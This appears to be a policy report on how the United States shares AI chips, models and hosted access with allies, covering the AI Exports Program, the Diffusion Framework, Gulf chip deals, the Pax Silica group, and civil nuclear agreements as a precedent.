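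The condition for accepting an offer, p × B − C > O, shows how this affects the price. Suppose that hosted access to the newest models would be worth $8 billion a year to an ally, but the ally sees only a 60% chance that it will last. Its expected value, p × B, is $4.8 billion. A delivery of chips might be worth only $6 billion a year, but the ally is 90% sure of keeping the use of them, which makes them worth $5.4 billion. The ally would prefer the chips. To match them, the leading state would have to offer hosted access worth $9 billion, or find some way to make its promise more believable. (These numbers are invented.)

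A permanent benefit creates the opposite problem, because the ally has less reason to keep its own promise once the chips have arrived. If it starts selling lithography machines to the rival again, the leading state can refuse to send more chips, but it can't easily recover the ones it has sent. Making a benefit more secure for the ally therefore reduces the leading state's leverage, so no benefit gives both sides everything they want.

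Deliveries in instalments are a compromise, and so are chips that the giver's companies still control. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement with elements of both. The department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar gains less independence from the larger share, since an American company can decide who uses those chips, but the United States takes less risk with them. The agreement includes rules on physical and remote access and on checking who the customers are.

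Money avoids part of the conflict because, although the giver can't take it back, paying it doesn't hand over any AI technology. It therefore suits things an ally does once, such as cancelling a contract or building a factory. If the ally's help is ongoing, such as years of export controls, an ongoing benefit fits better, because each side can stop if the other does. Cold War aid worked roughly this way in principle, but the United States found the threat to stop aid too drastic to use. Such a threat would be more believable if the giver could reduce the benefit gradually instead of only ending it.

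### Adjusting hosted access

A provider can limit an ally's hosted access without cutting it off. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes several settings that the provider can adjust separately, and each one takes away something different from the ally.

**Model generation.** The United States could offer models one to three generations behind its best. Free alternatives limit their value, since recent Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, according to Lawfare. An older American model would be worth more if the strongest models were no longer on general sale. Justen points out that even a previous-generation model could then be better than anything an ordinary customer could buy.

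A narrow model, such as one built for healthcare or supply chains, is easier to test than a general-purpose model, but it can't help with problems outside its field. Several narrow models might satisfy an ally that mainly wants better public services, but probably not one that wants its software companies to compete with American ones.

**Output filters.** The provider can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate program can check the model's answers before the user sees them. These filters are especially a problem for security agencies. An agency looking for weaknesses in its country's power grid needs a model that will discuss how to attack one, so filters that suit the general public would block much of its work.

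**Monitoring.** The provider can watch requests as they arrive, audit the records periodically, or do very little. Close monitoring makes misuse easier to catch, but it would also show the provider what an ally's intelligence service is interested in. A bank or a drug company might have similar objections.

The provider can slow the model down or limit how many copies run at once. This reduces the amount of work the ally can do with the model but doesn't make each answer worse. If one copy did the work of one analyst, 1,000 copies would be ample for a ministry but far too few to support a national industry. Such a limit may appeal to a leading state that wants to help an ally defend itself without helping it do large-scale AI research.

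Justen's list also covers how much the provider reveals about the model's design and training, which could matter to an ally that wants to judge for itself whether the model is safe. Another item is whether the provider supplies computing power only for running existing models or for training new ones as well.

Different users in the same country could get different settings. A cybersecurity agency might get the newest model with few filters, in return for close monitoring and a limit on copies. The country's businesses might get an older general model with strict filters, no limit on copies and only occasional audits. The agency's package would require more trust between governments, while the package for businesses would probably benefit the economy more. Adjusting the settings would also give the leading state a milder penalty than cutting off access. It could respond to a small breach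 by lowering the limit on copies until the ally had fixed the problem.

### The American AI Exports Program

The main US effort to spread American AI abroad works through sales. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directs the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The order is meant to extend the American lead and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025 by asking for public comments, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*.

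The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which the Commerce Department's trade agency opened in April 2026. Companies apply in groups, called consortia, and each group must offer a "full-stack" package with five layers:

- hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud services
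- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, farming or defence

A consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but a customer doesn't have to buy them all. The lead company must have its main place of business in the United States and can't be a subsidiary of a foreign company. The other members can be foreign, as long as they have no disqualifying ties to a "country of concern" such as China. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the AI model. The department also looks for at least 51% American content in the hardware, by value. That could be hard to meet for packages built around chips from Taiwan, but a proposal that falls short isn't automatically disqualified.

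The rules allow the department, in exceptional cases, to approve a package in which a foreign "national champion" supplies the AI models or the largest part of the hardware, but only for the champion's home country. Under this exception, France's Mistral could supply the models for a package sold in France, if the department agreed that this served American interests, but not for one sold in Germany. The exception would therefore give little help to an ally that wanted to build an export industry.

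Once the department has approved a package, American officials can promote it to foreign governments and introduce the companies to possible buyers. The consortium can also get referrals to federal agencies that offer loans or insurance, and priority review of its export licences. Under the call for proposals, approval doesn't guarantee a licence, financing or a customer.

The programme received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department named the first 33 approved packages on 16 November 2026. By then the department had changed the programme's name to the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now prefers the term "Super Intelligence". Another phase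 opened on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal and don't offer all five layers.

Consortia could apply without a buyer, so these approvals are not sales. American diplomats are to offer the approved packages to foreign customers from a "menu". The Commerce Department announced the Qatar deal a week after the first approvals but did not present it as a result of the programme.

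### Whether a sale counts as a benefit

American officials present the American AI Exports Program as benefiting allies as well as American companies, though the allies would pay for the AI they receive. *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes the department's under secretary for international trade on the need to "export our AI to allies around the world".

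Which benefits to offer depends partly on what sharing means. Dennis and colleagues define it broadly enough that a programme that finds foreign customers for American AI could qualify, and they suggest export loans as one way to share. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing more strictly, as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains under safe conditions. Its framework includes redistributing money, transferring technology and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. A sale at the market price redistributes nothing, although the buyer may still gain a great deal from it.

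A sale gives an ally a reason to cooperate on security only to the extent that the government's help improves on what the ally could have bought anyway. Suppose a government loan lets the ally buy a $1 billion package at an interest rate one percentage point lower than a bank would charge. The loan saves the ally about $10 million in the first year. That seems unlikely to persuade the ally to give up billions of dollars in equipment sales.

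Previous American financing was small even by this standard. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 for low- and middle-income countries to buy American AI. The new programme could lead to much larger loans, but so far it includes only a promise to refer companies to the lenders.

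Some critics warn that the programme could support sales that would have happened anyway. CNAS (2025) recommended using public money only for strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver, and concentrating on "swing markets", where companies may invest less than American interests would justify. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) similarly argue that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy, not to approve deals that industry would pursue regardless.

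The rules partly address this criticism by favouring proposals for countries where American support could keep a buyer from choosing a supplier in a country of concern. But the first approvals include companies that hardly seem to need the help. Salesforce's package consists largely of its existing cloud, data and AI products, and Stan reports that the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

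Buying American AI through the programme also does not commit a foreign government to cooperate on security. The programme's security requirements apply to the companies and what they sell, so a government could buy an approved package without tightening its export controls or passing a law on dangerous AI. The purchase might still serve American security by keeping a Chinese supplier out, and it might make the country more reliant on American technology.

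A country's purchase of American technology is sometimes a concession it makes in return for other benefits. Mintz describes a trade agreement from October 2025 in which Malaysian firms committed to buying about $150 billion of American semiconductors, aerospace products and data-centre equipment over five years. Malaysia also agreed not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals to the United States. In return, it received lower American tariffs.

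A sale counts as a benefit when the buyer could not otherwise get the product. Qatar will pay for its chips, but American permission to import them is itself valuable because no other country can supply equally good chips in large numbers. Priority in delivery would also be valuable when chips were scarce.

Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could create this kind of benefit by putting new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offering to relax them in exchange for concessions. The November chip rule shows how a security measure can look like this tactic. Its stated purpose of preventing diversion to China is reasonable, but a Malaysian company now needs American permission for advanced chips, a year after Malaysian firms promised to buy more American technology. If Washington later grants that permission in exchange for a new favour,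 Malaysia may see it as the return of something it already had.

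## Choosing the partners and how much each receives

A leading state that shares AI selectively has to decide which countries qualify and how much each should get. In November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar import large numbers of advanced chips, but tightened its rules on exporting them to Malaysia. No treaty obliges the United States to defend either country, so defense commitments can't explain the difference.

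### Five grounds for choosing

Treaty allies are the most obvious partners. The leading state has already promised to defend them, so it benefits when their networks are harder to attack. Its officials are also used to sharing secrets with theirs. But the United States signed most of its defence treaties in the 1940s and 1950s, and they are a poor guide to who matters in AI. The AI industry depends on Taiwan for chips, yet Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980.

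The leading state could instead choose the countries that hold bottlenecks in the supply chain. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the Financial Times that chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

The leading state can also choose partners by their security standards, because a partner that can't guard its chips or model weights may lose them to a rival. Ties to that rival can count against a country because they make leaks more likely, or in its favour because the leading state has more to gain by winning it over. Wealth matters too, since a rich partner can build its own data centres and perhaps pay for some of the leading state's.

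These grounds rank the Netherlands, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) very differently:

| Ground | Netherlands | Poland | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with the United States | Yes, through NATO | Yes, through NATO | No |
| Bottleneck held | EUV lithography machines | None in chipmaking | None in chipmaking, but plenty of energy |
| Security standards | Long-standing export controls | EU and NATO rules | Special conditions agreed with Washington |
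| Ties to China | Large sales of chip equipment | Few in advanced technology | Its main AI company once relied on Chinese hardware |
| Ability to pay | High | Moderate | Very high |

A leading state that ranked partners by treaties would put the Netherlands and Poland tied for first and the UAE last. If it ranked them by money, the UAE would come first and Poland last. Only the Netherlands holds a bottleneck, but it sells more sensitive equipment to China than Poland or the UAE does.

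The grounds for choosing an ally also affect the size of the offer. An ally accepts only if the promised benefit is worth more to it than (C + O) / p, which sets the lower limit. The leading state would offer no more than the ally's help is worth to it. Between those limits, the amount depends largely on whether another country could provide the same help.

Suppose, for illustration, that a site for data centres is worth $5 billion a year to the leading state, and two countries would each provide one for $1 billion. Because the two compete, the leading state can pay little more than $1 billion. If the same $5 billion gain depends instead on a machine that only one country makes, that country can demand most of it. A loyal ally that can be replaced can therefore expect a smaller offer than a less reliable ally that is the only supplier of something the leading state needs.

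The number of partners matters most for benefits that can leak. If each of n partners had a 2% chance per year (an invented figure) of losing a copy of a model's weights, and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18% for 10 partners and 40% for 25. A leading state might therefore share threat warnings with dozens of countries but share weights with very few, if any.

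### The AI Diffusion Framework

The United States once tried to settle these questions for the whole world in a single rule. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted countries into three groups:

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No national limit |
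| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | A national cap, with exceptions |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

The Bureau set the cap in units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Each middle-group country could import chips totaling 790 million units from 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, counted for about 15,800 units, so the cap came to roughly 50,000 H100s per country.

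Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards the cap. A government that signed an agreement with the United States on export controls and security could double its cap to about 100,000 chips, so it knew in advance how many extra chips its cooperation would earn.

Companies could also apply for an authorisation that let them build data centres without a licence for each shipment. A company based in the top group had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power within that group and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company based in the middle group that met the security requirements could instead get a national authorisation for up to about 320,000 chips over two years.

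These percentages would have let American cloud companies expand abroad while most of their computing power stayed in the United States or with close partners. The framework also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, covering unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies based in the top group were largely exempt.

The middle group contained 19 of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the EU's 27. The group included Poland, although it spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO country. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected the day the rule was announced and asked for all EU countries to be able to buy American chips without limits. Although the EU is a single market, the rule would have let a company build as much as it liked in Germany but not across the border in Poland.

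Few of the smaller European countries were likely to buy 50,000 advanced chips by 2027, so the cap probably mattered less to them than the ranking. Washington had told governments that relied on it for defence that it trusted them less than it trusted their neighbours. It had also shown that it could limit their AI industries whenever it chose.

The framework never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

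Older rules stayed in place, including a 2023 licence requirement for sending advanced chips to the Gulf states and some other countries. Most of Europe went back to buying without a cap. Washington now negotiated the numbers deal by deal for countries that needed licences. The November 2026 rule brought back a list of countries, but with only five on it.

Negotiating country by country spares allies a public ranking and lets a partner with something special to offer get more, but it also makes the terms harder to predict. Under the framework, Poland would have known its limit for three years and how to raise it. A government that depends on a negotiated licence has to guess how the next administration or trade dispute will affect it.

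### The Gulf agreements

President Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day his administration announced the end of the framework. By the time he left the region, the United States had agreed to large AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, two countries with which it had no mutual defence treaty.

The UAE planned an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42, a state-linked Emirati AI company, would build the campus, and American companies would operate much of it. Reuters reported that under a preliminary agreement the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies.

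In return, the UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones, prevent the diversion of chips, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If both countries carry this out, the UAE will pay for the data centres in both countries and gain a great deal of computing power without catching up with the United States.

Saudi Arabia set up an AI company called Humain, owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia agreed to sell Humain 18,000 top-end chips first and several hundred thousand more over five years.

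The chips needed licences, which came slowly. In November 2025, six months after the announcements, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. G42's limit was 35% of what it would have received in a single year under the reported plan.

American companies had started earlier. Microsoft said that month that it had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. It had also received permission in September to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. Both administrations were evidently more comfortable with chips in the Gulf if an American company controlled them.

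G42's history helps explain the caution. The company had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and had to agree to remove it before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. The UAE has since gone further and proposed a platform that would let others verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). A country without a treaty has more reason than Poland to make such an offer, because it has to earn trust that an ally may already expect.

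The UAE's money and energy thus secured it plans for far more computing power than the framework would have allowed most NATO members. But the Gulf is a dangerous place to concentrate it, because data centres in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh can't be moved if fighting reaches them. During the Iran war of 2026, ships stopped passing through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Helberg concluded from this that ports, cables and other infrastructure become a battlefield.

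### Who belongs to Pax Silica

The Gulf agreements are bilateral. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the American attempt to bring many partners into one group. Reports give very different numbers of members, partly because governments have signed three separate documents:

| Date | Document | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | 7 at first, 24 after the June 2026 summit, 25 by August |
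| June 2026 | Joint statement on AI opportunity | 35 |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | 10 on the day of signing |

Sources disagree even on how many countries signed Pax Silica at its launch. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the Netherlands and the UAE as signatories. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) names only the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the record of a January event with Helberg, names the same seven. The Dutch and Emirati delegations attended, but their governments signed later. Taiwan, Canada and the EU came as guests, and Taiwan and Canada are still observers.

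Seven more countries joined by early May 2026: Qatar, the UAE, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway. For the second summit, in Washington that June, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine new parties, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten. Ten matches the total of 24 that The National reports. Italy signed at the end of July, which explains ITIF's count of 25.

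The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) reports that 35 countries and regions signed the joint statement. Middle East AI News uses this figure for Pax Silica's membership, so its count includes countries that have not signed the Declaration.

Pax Silica's original seven members were mostly treaty allies and advanced manufacturers. Later members offer other advantages. Qatar and the UAE bring money and energy, the Philippines has nickel and land for factories, and Panama controls the Panama Canal. India has a huge market and many engineers, and its absence from the launch had drawn complaints in India. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some observers called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. That prospect makes joining more attractive to countries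 worried about being left out.

### What the members have agreed to

The Declaration of December 2025 says little about who will do what. It uses the verbs "affirm", "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". Its signatories intend to cooperate on investment security and to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. In the passage closest to a promise of AI benefits, they say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The passage sets no quantity or deadline and doesn't define a trusted partner.

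MLex describes the June statement as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, and Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". This is almost the opposite of the bargain in *Chips for Peace*, in which members would earn benefits by regulating dangerous AI at home. If a government asked its partners to sign this statement and later wanted them to ban some systems, it would have to explain the change.

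The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November comes closer to a security agreement. Its ten signatories were the original seven plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two categories of assets they agreed to protect. The first, sensitive technologies, includes goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. The second, critical infrastructure, includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage them.

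The declaration also proposes five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial and logistics hubs
- the security and resilience of AI itself

Signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules on sensitive technology, which each country would still write for itself. 凤凰网 observes that the declaration creates neither a common list of controlled goods nor legally binding limits on exports to China. CoCom also had no treaty behind it, but it did have item-by-item lists. The San Francisco signatories have so far agreed only on what kinds of things deserve protection.

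Another weakness is that neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan was among the ten signatories, although they hold two of the most important bottlenecks. The Financial Times expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within days, according to 凤凰网, but some EU governments worried that the American terms were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to make its own technology rules. While Washington was asking the Dutch to cooperate voluntarily, Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would not require their consent.

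### The money and the gains from membership

Little money supports any of this so far. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that the announcement does not mean Congress has appropriated the money, and could not establish how much the department had committed or spent.

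Even if Congress provides the full $250 million, that is only about $10 million for each of the 24 signatories other than the United States. The full amount is less than 3% of the $9 billion in ASML sales reportedly at risk from the MATCH Act. The fund may be enough to get a mine or a refinery started, but it could not compensate an ally for giving up a major export.

A second project, Pax Pass, would give partners faster processing for valuable AI supplies passing through Panama. Helberg announced it at the June summit. In August the department invited bids to build a cargo-checking system there, with up to $50 million available for an award and eight days to apply. The official listing showed total funding of $0, a discrepancy that Bureaucracy Times says needs explaining but doesn't prove the money was missing. Faster processing in Panama would be a benefit that outsiders wouldn't automatically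 get, though a modest one.

Pax Silica membership has not guaranteed access to American AI. Singapore signed both the original Declaration and the San Francisco one, but it is on the November list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Saudi Arabia has not signed the Declaration, yet Humain received its authorisation. The June export order against Anthropic, issued less than two weeks before the summit, covered "any foreign national" and made no exception for Pax Silica members. When The National asked about the order, a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". The G7 would not have needed separate talks about access for "trusted partners" if Pax Silica had already provided it.

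### Whether joining is worth it

Critics in Europe object to Pax Silica on two grounds that are hard to reconcile. One is that it is too weak to protect anyone. The European Commission confirmed in June that the Declaration is a political statement with no legal force, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A member that loses access to a model or a chip therefore has no legal right under the Declaration to get it back.

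The other objection is that the plan is strong enough to pull Europe further into the American system. France has been especially hostile, and Tao reports a French description of the plan as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe lacks a coherent industrial policy for semiconductors, which weakens its bargaining position even though it controls the lithography bottleneck through ASML. Washington can bargain with European governments one at a time if they join separately.

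Both objections could be right. The Declaration doesn't oblige a member to do anything, but a government that has signed it may find it harder to refuse when the United States later proposes matching export controls. The United States would face less pressure from members, because most of them need its chips and models more than it needs any one of them.

The case for joining Pax Silica is that it commits a country to very little at this stage, since the group is non-binding and a member can leave without penalty. The working groups may also write rules that affect members and non-members alike, and members can argue over the drafts. Middle East AI News credits the UAE with joining early for this reason. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission expects membership to create opportunities for European business and even to support the EU's technological sovereignty.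 The sovereignty claim is hard to accept without knowing what the working groups will decide.

Even an uncertain benefit may justify signing a declaration, since an ally gives up almost nothing by doing so. But an ally that stops a billion-dollar export in the hope of being treated as a trusted partner is relying on a promise that the United States hasn't made. It would do better to sign and withhold its main concession until Washington offers something specific in return.

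A bargain that a foreign ministry likes can still fail if the people who live near the site see only its drawbacks, and the Philippines has faced such drawbacks sooner than most. The Philippines, a treaty ally, plans a 4,000-acre industrial hub under Pax Silica in New Clark City, north of Manila. Farmers' groups fear that the hub will take agricultural land, and environmental groups worry about its use of water and electricity. In May the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people protested against the plan in November.

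### Countries outside the group

China's government objects to the whole approach. On 16 November its foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and opposing "closed and exclusive" circles drawn along ideological lines. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, warns that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' companies of customers.

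The economic argument has some force, as ASML's dependence on Chinese sales shows. China's appeal to common wealth is less convincing because it has restricted its own exports of gallium and rare earths. Still, countries with different interests from China's may share its objection. Singapore and Kazakhstan evidently don't want to choose sides, since both have signed the Pax Silica Declaration and also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025.

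No African government or low-income country has signed the Pax Silica Declaration. This follows from the selection criteria, since a poor country seldom has a defence treaty with the United States, a step in chipmaking that others need, or the money for a large data centre. It also fails to qualify if it can't afford strict security.

One objection is that this kind of sharing widens the gap between partners and other countries. Partners get chips and models first, and their companies gain customers and experienced engineers, which help them attract the next round of investment. Other countries start later and buy from the partners. When chips are scarce, a large delivery to one partner may also make everyone else wait longer. By Adan and colleagues' standard of fair distribution, a deal with Qatar or the Netherlands hardly counts as benefit sharing.

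One reply is that these agreements were never meant to reduce poverty. The United States paying the Netherlands for its help may not leave a poor country any worse off, and that country can still run Chinese or other models whose weights are free to download. Equal treatment might not help such a country much. The Diffusion Framework gave nearly every middle-group country the same cap of 50,000 chips, rich or poor, but a country without reliable electricity could not have used even a tenth of them.

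That reply works better for chips than for safety. A leading state has its own reasons to share some benefits with poor countries, since epidemics and reckless developers can cross borders. Warnings about threats, epidemic-detection tools and hosted models for hospitals would cost the United States little and transfer little power. It could offer them to every country that wanted them, and reserve chips and other benefits that are hard to take back for partners that give something substantial in return.

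## Setting conditions and checking that they are kept

A leading state that shares AI needs rules for how its partners use what they receive and a way to detect violations. The United States has experience with this from civil nuclear technology, which it has shared under written conditions since the 1950s.

### The nuclear bargain

Civil and military nuclear programmes use much of the same equipment. Most power reactors run on uranium in which 3% to 5% of the atoms are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5% can also enrich it to 90%. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel for use in new fuel or a weapon.

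In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. He thought one advantage of the plan was that it could begin before countries agreed on a complete system of worldwide inspection. Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, but it never became the large store of uranium he had described. Countries shared most nuclear technology through bilateral agreements, and the IAEA became best known for checking how they used it.

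The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made the exchange more general. Under Article I, the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other countries make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to acquire any. Article III requires those members to accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

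Article IV doesn't specify how much technology anyone must share, or when. A country that wants a reactor still has to negotiate with a supplier, and the supplier can add its own conditions.

American conditions come mainly from section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. An American company can't export a reactor or its fuel until the two governments have a "123 agreement", and each export then needs a licence. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a report for Congress, list nine conditions that an agreement must normally meet. Several would make sense for AI:

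- The recipient accepts inspection of the transferred items for as long as they exist.
- It doesn't use them for nuclear explosives or any military purpose.
- It guards them properly.
- It doesn't pass them to another country without American consent.
- It doesn't enrich or reprocess the material without American consent.
- The United States can demand everything back if the recipient tests a nuclear device or ends inspections.

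The consent rights cover more than the goods the United States supplied. If a country runs an American reactor on fuel from elsewhere, it still needs American permission to reprocess the used fuel, because the plutonium came from an American reactor.

The United States can give this permission one shipment at a time or decades in advance. In 1978 it approved a single Japanese request to send used fuel to Britain for reprocessing. After ten years of similar requests, a new agreement gave Japan 30 years' advance consent for shipments to Europe. This let Japanese electricity companies plan ahead, but the United States gave up most of its chances to reconsider. India also received advance consent, on condition that it first built a new reprocessing plant under IAEA inspection.

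### Strict and loose agreements

The U.S. government's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) with the UAE is much stricter than usual. It bans enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the UAE, even with material and equipment that have no connection to the United States. The UAE also had to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers, before American exports could begin. The 2014 agreement with Vietnam is closer to the norm, and the one the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 is looser in important ways.

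| Term | UAE (2009) | Vietnam (2014) | Saudi Arabia (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned | American consent needed for material covered by the agreement, plus a non-binding intention to buy fuel abroad | Possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing |
| Additional Protocol | Required before exports | Not a condition, though Vietnam has accepted it | Not required |
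| Grounds for demanding items back | A nuclear test, an end to inspections, or any enrichment or reprocessing | A nuclear test or an end to inspections | A nuclear test or an end to inspections |

Ordinary IAEA inspections check the nuclear material that a country has declared. In the early 1990s, discoveries in Iraq and North Korea showed that this was not enough to find secret work. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit uranium mines and centrifuge workshops that hold no declared material, take environmental samples over a wide area, and ask to see undeclared sites (Arms Control Association, 2026).

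Saudi Arabia instead agreed to a special inspection arrangement. IAEA inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site, but only where the two countries are working together. The Arms Control Association opposes the agreement and argues that inspectors may be unable to follow up evidence of secret work elsewhere. Zengerle (2026) reported on 1 December, in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, that opponents expected the Senate to vote within days on blocking the agreement. AGSI (2026), in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, nevertheless expects it to take effect later that month.

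The UAE protected itself against a situation like this in its agreement, which entitles it to terms no less favourable than those the United States gives any other country in the Middle East without nuclear weapons. It may now ask to reopen the ban on enrichment. A concession to one partner can therefore spread to others. AI partners have reason to ask for the same clause, since the United States has changed its chip limits several times since January 2025.

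The UAE agreement is also firmer about what the UAE must do than about what it will receive. The UAE "shall not" have enrichment plants, whereas the United States "shall endeavor" to take the steps needed for a reliable supply of fuel. The Pax Silica Declaration also uses "endeavor" when it discusses access to AI.

Supporters of the Saudi agreement argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the technology with fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association replies that neither has yet given Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, and that Russia prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of a reactor. Still, a supplier can't insist on strict terms if the customer has a good alternative. CNAS judges that the United States is losing some of its ability to use civil nuclear sales to stop the spread of weapons.

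### Whether civil nuclear help spread the bomb

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, is the best-known failure of a peaceful-use promise. Canada had supplied a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. India promised both countries that it would use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes. It then separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant, exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

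The promise hadn't mentioned explosions, and IAEA inspectors weren't checking the reactor. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1978 Congress tightened the American rules, so that recipients had to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities, and exports had to end if a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state tested a device. American agreements now rule out "any nuclear explosive device", whatever its purpose. But in 2008, although India had kept its weapons, Congress approved a nuclear agreement with it after exempting it from some of the usual requirements.

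Political scientists disagree about whether India's case is typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compared countries that received civil nuclear help with countries that didn't. He found that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

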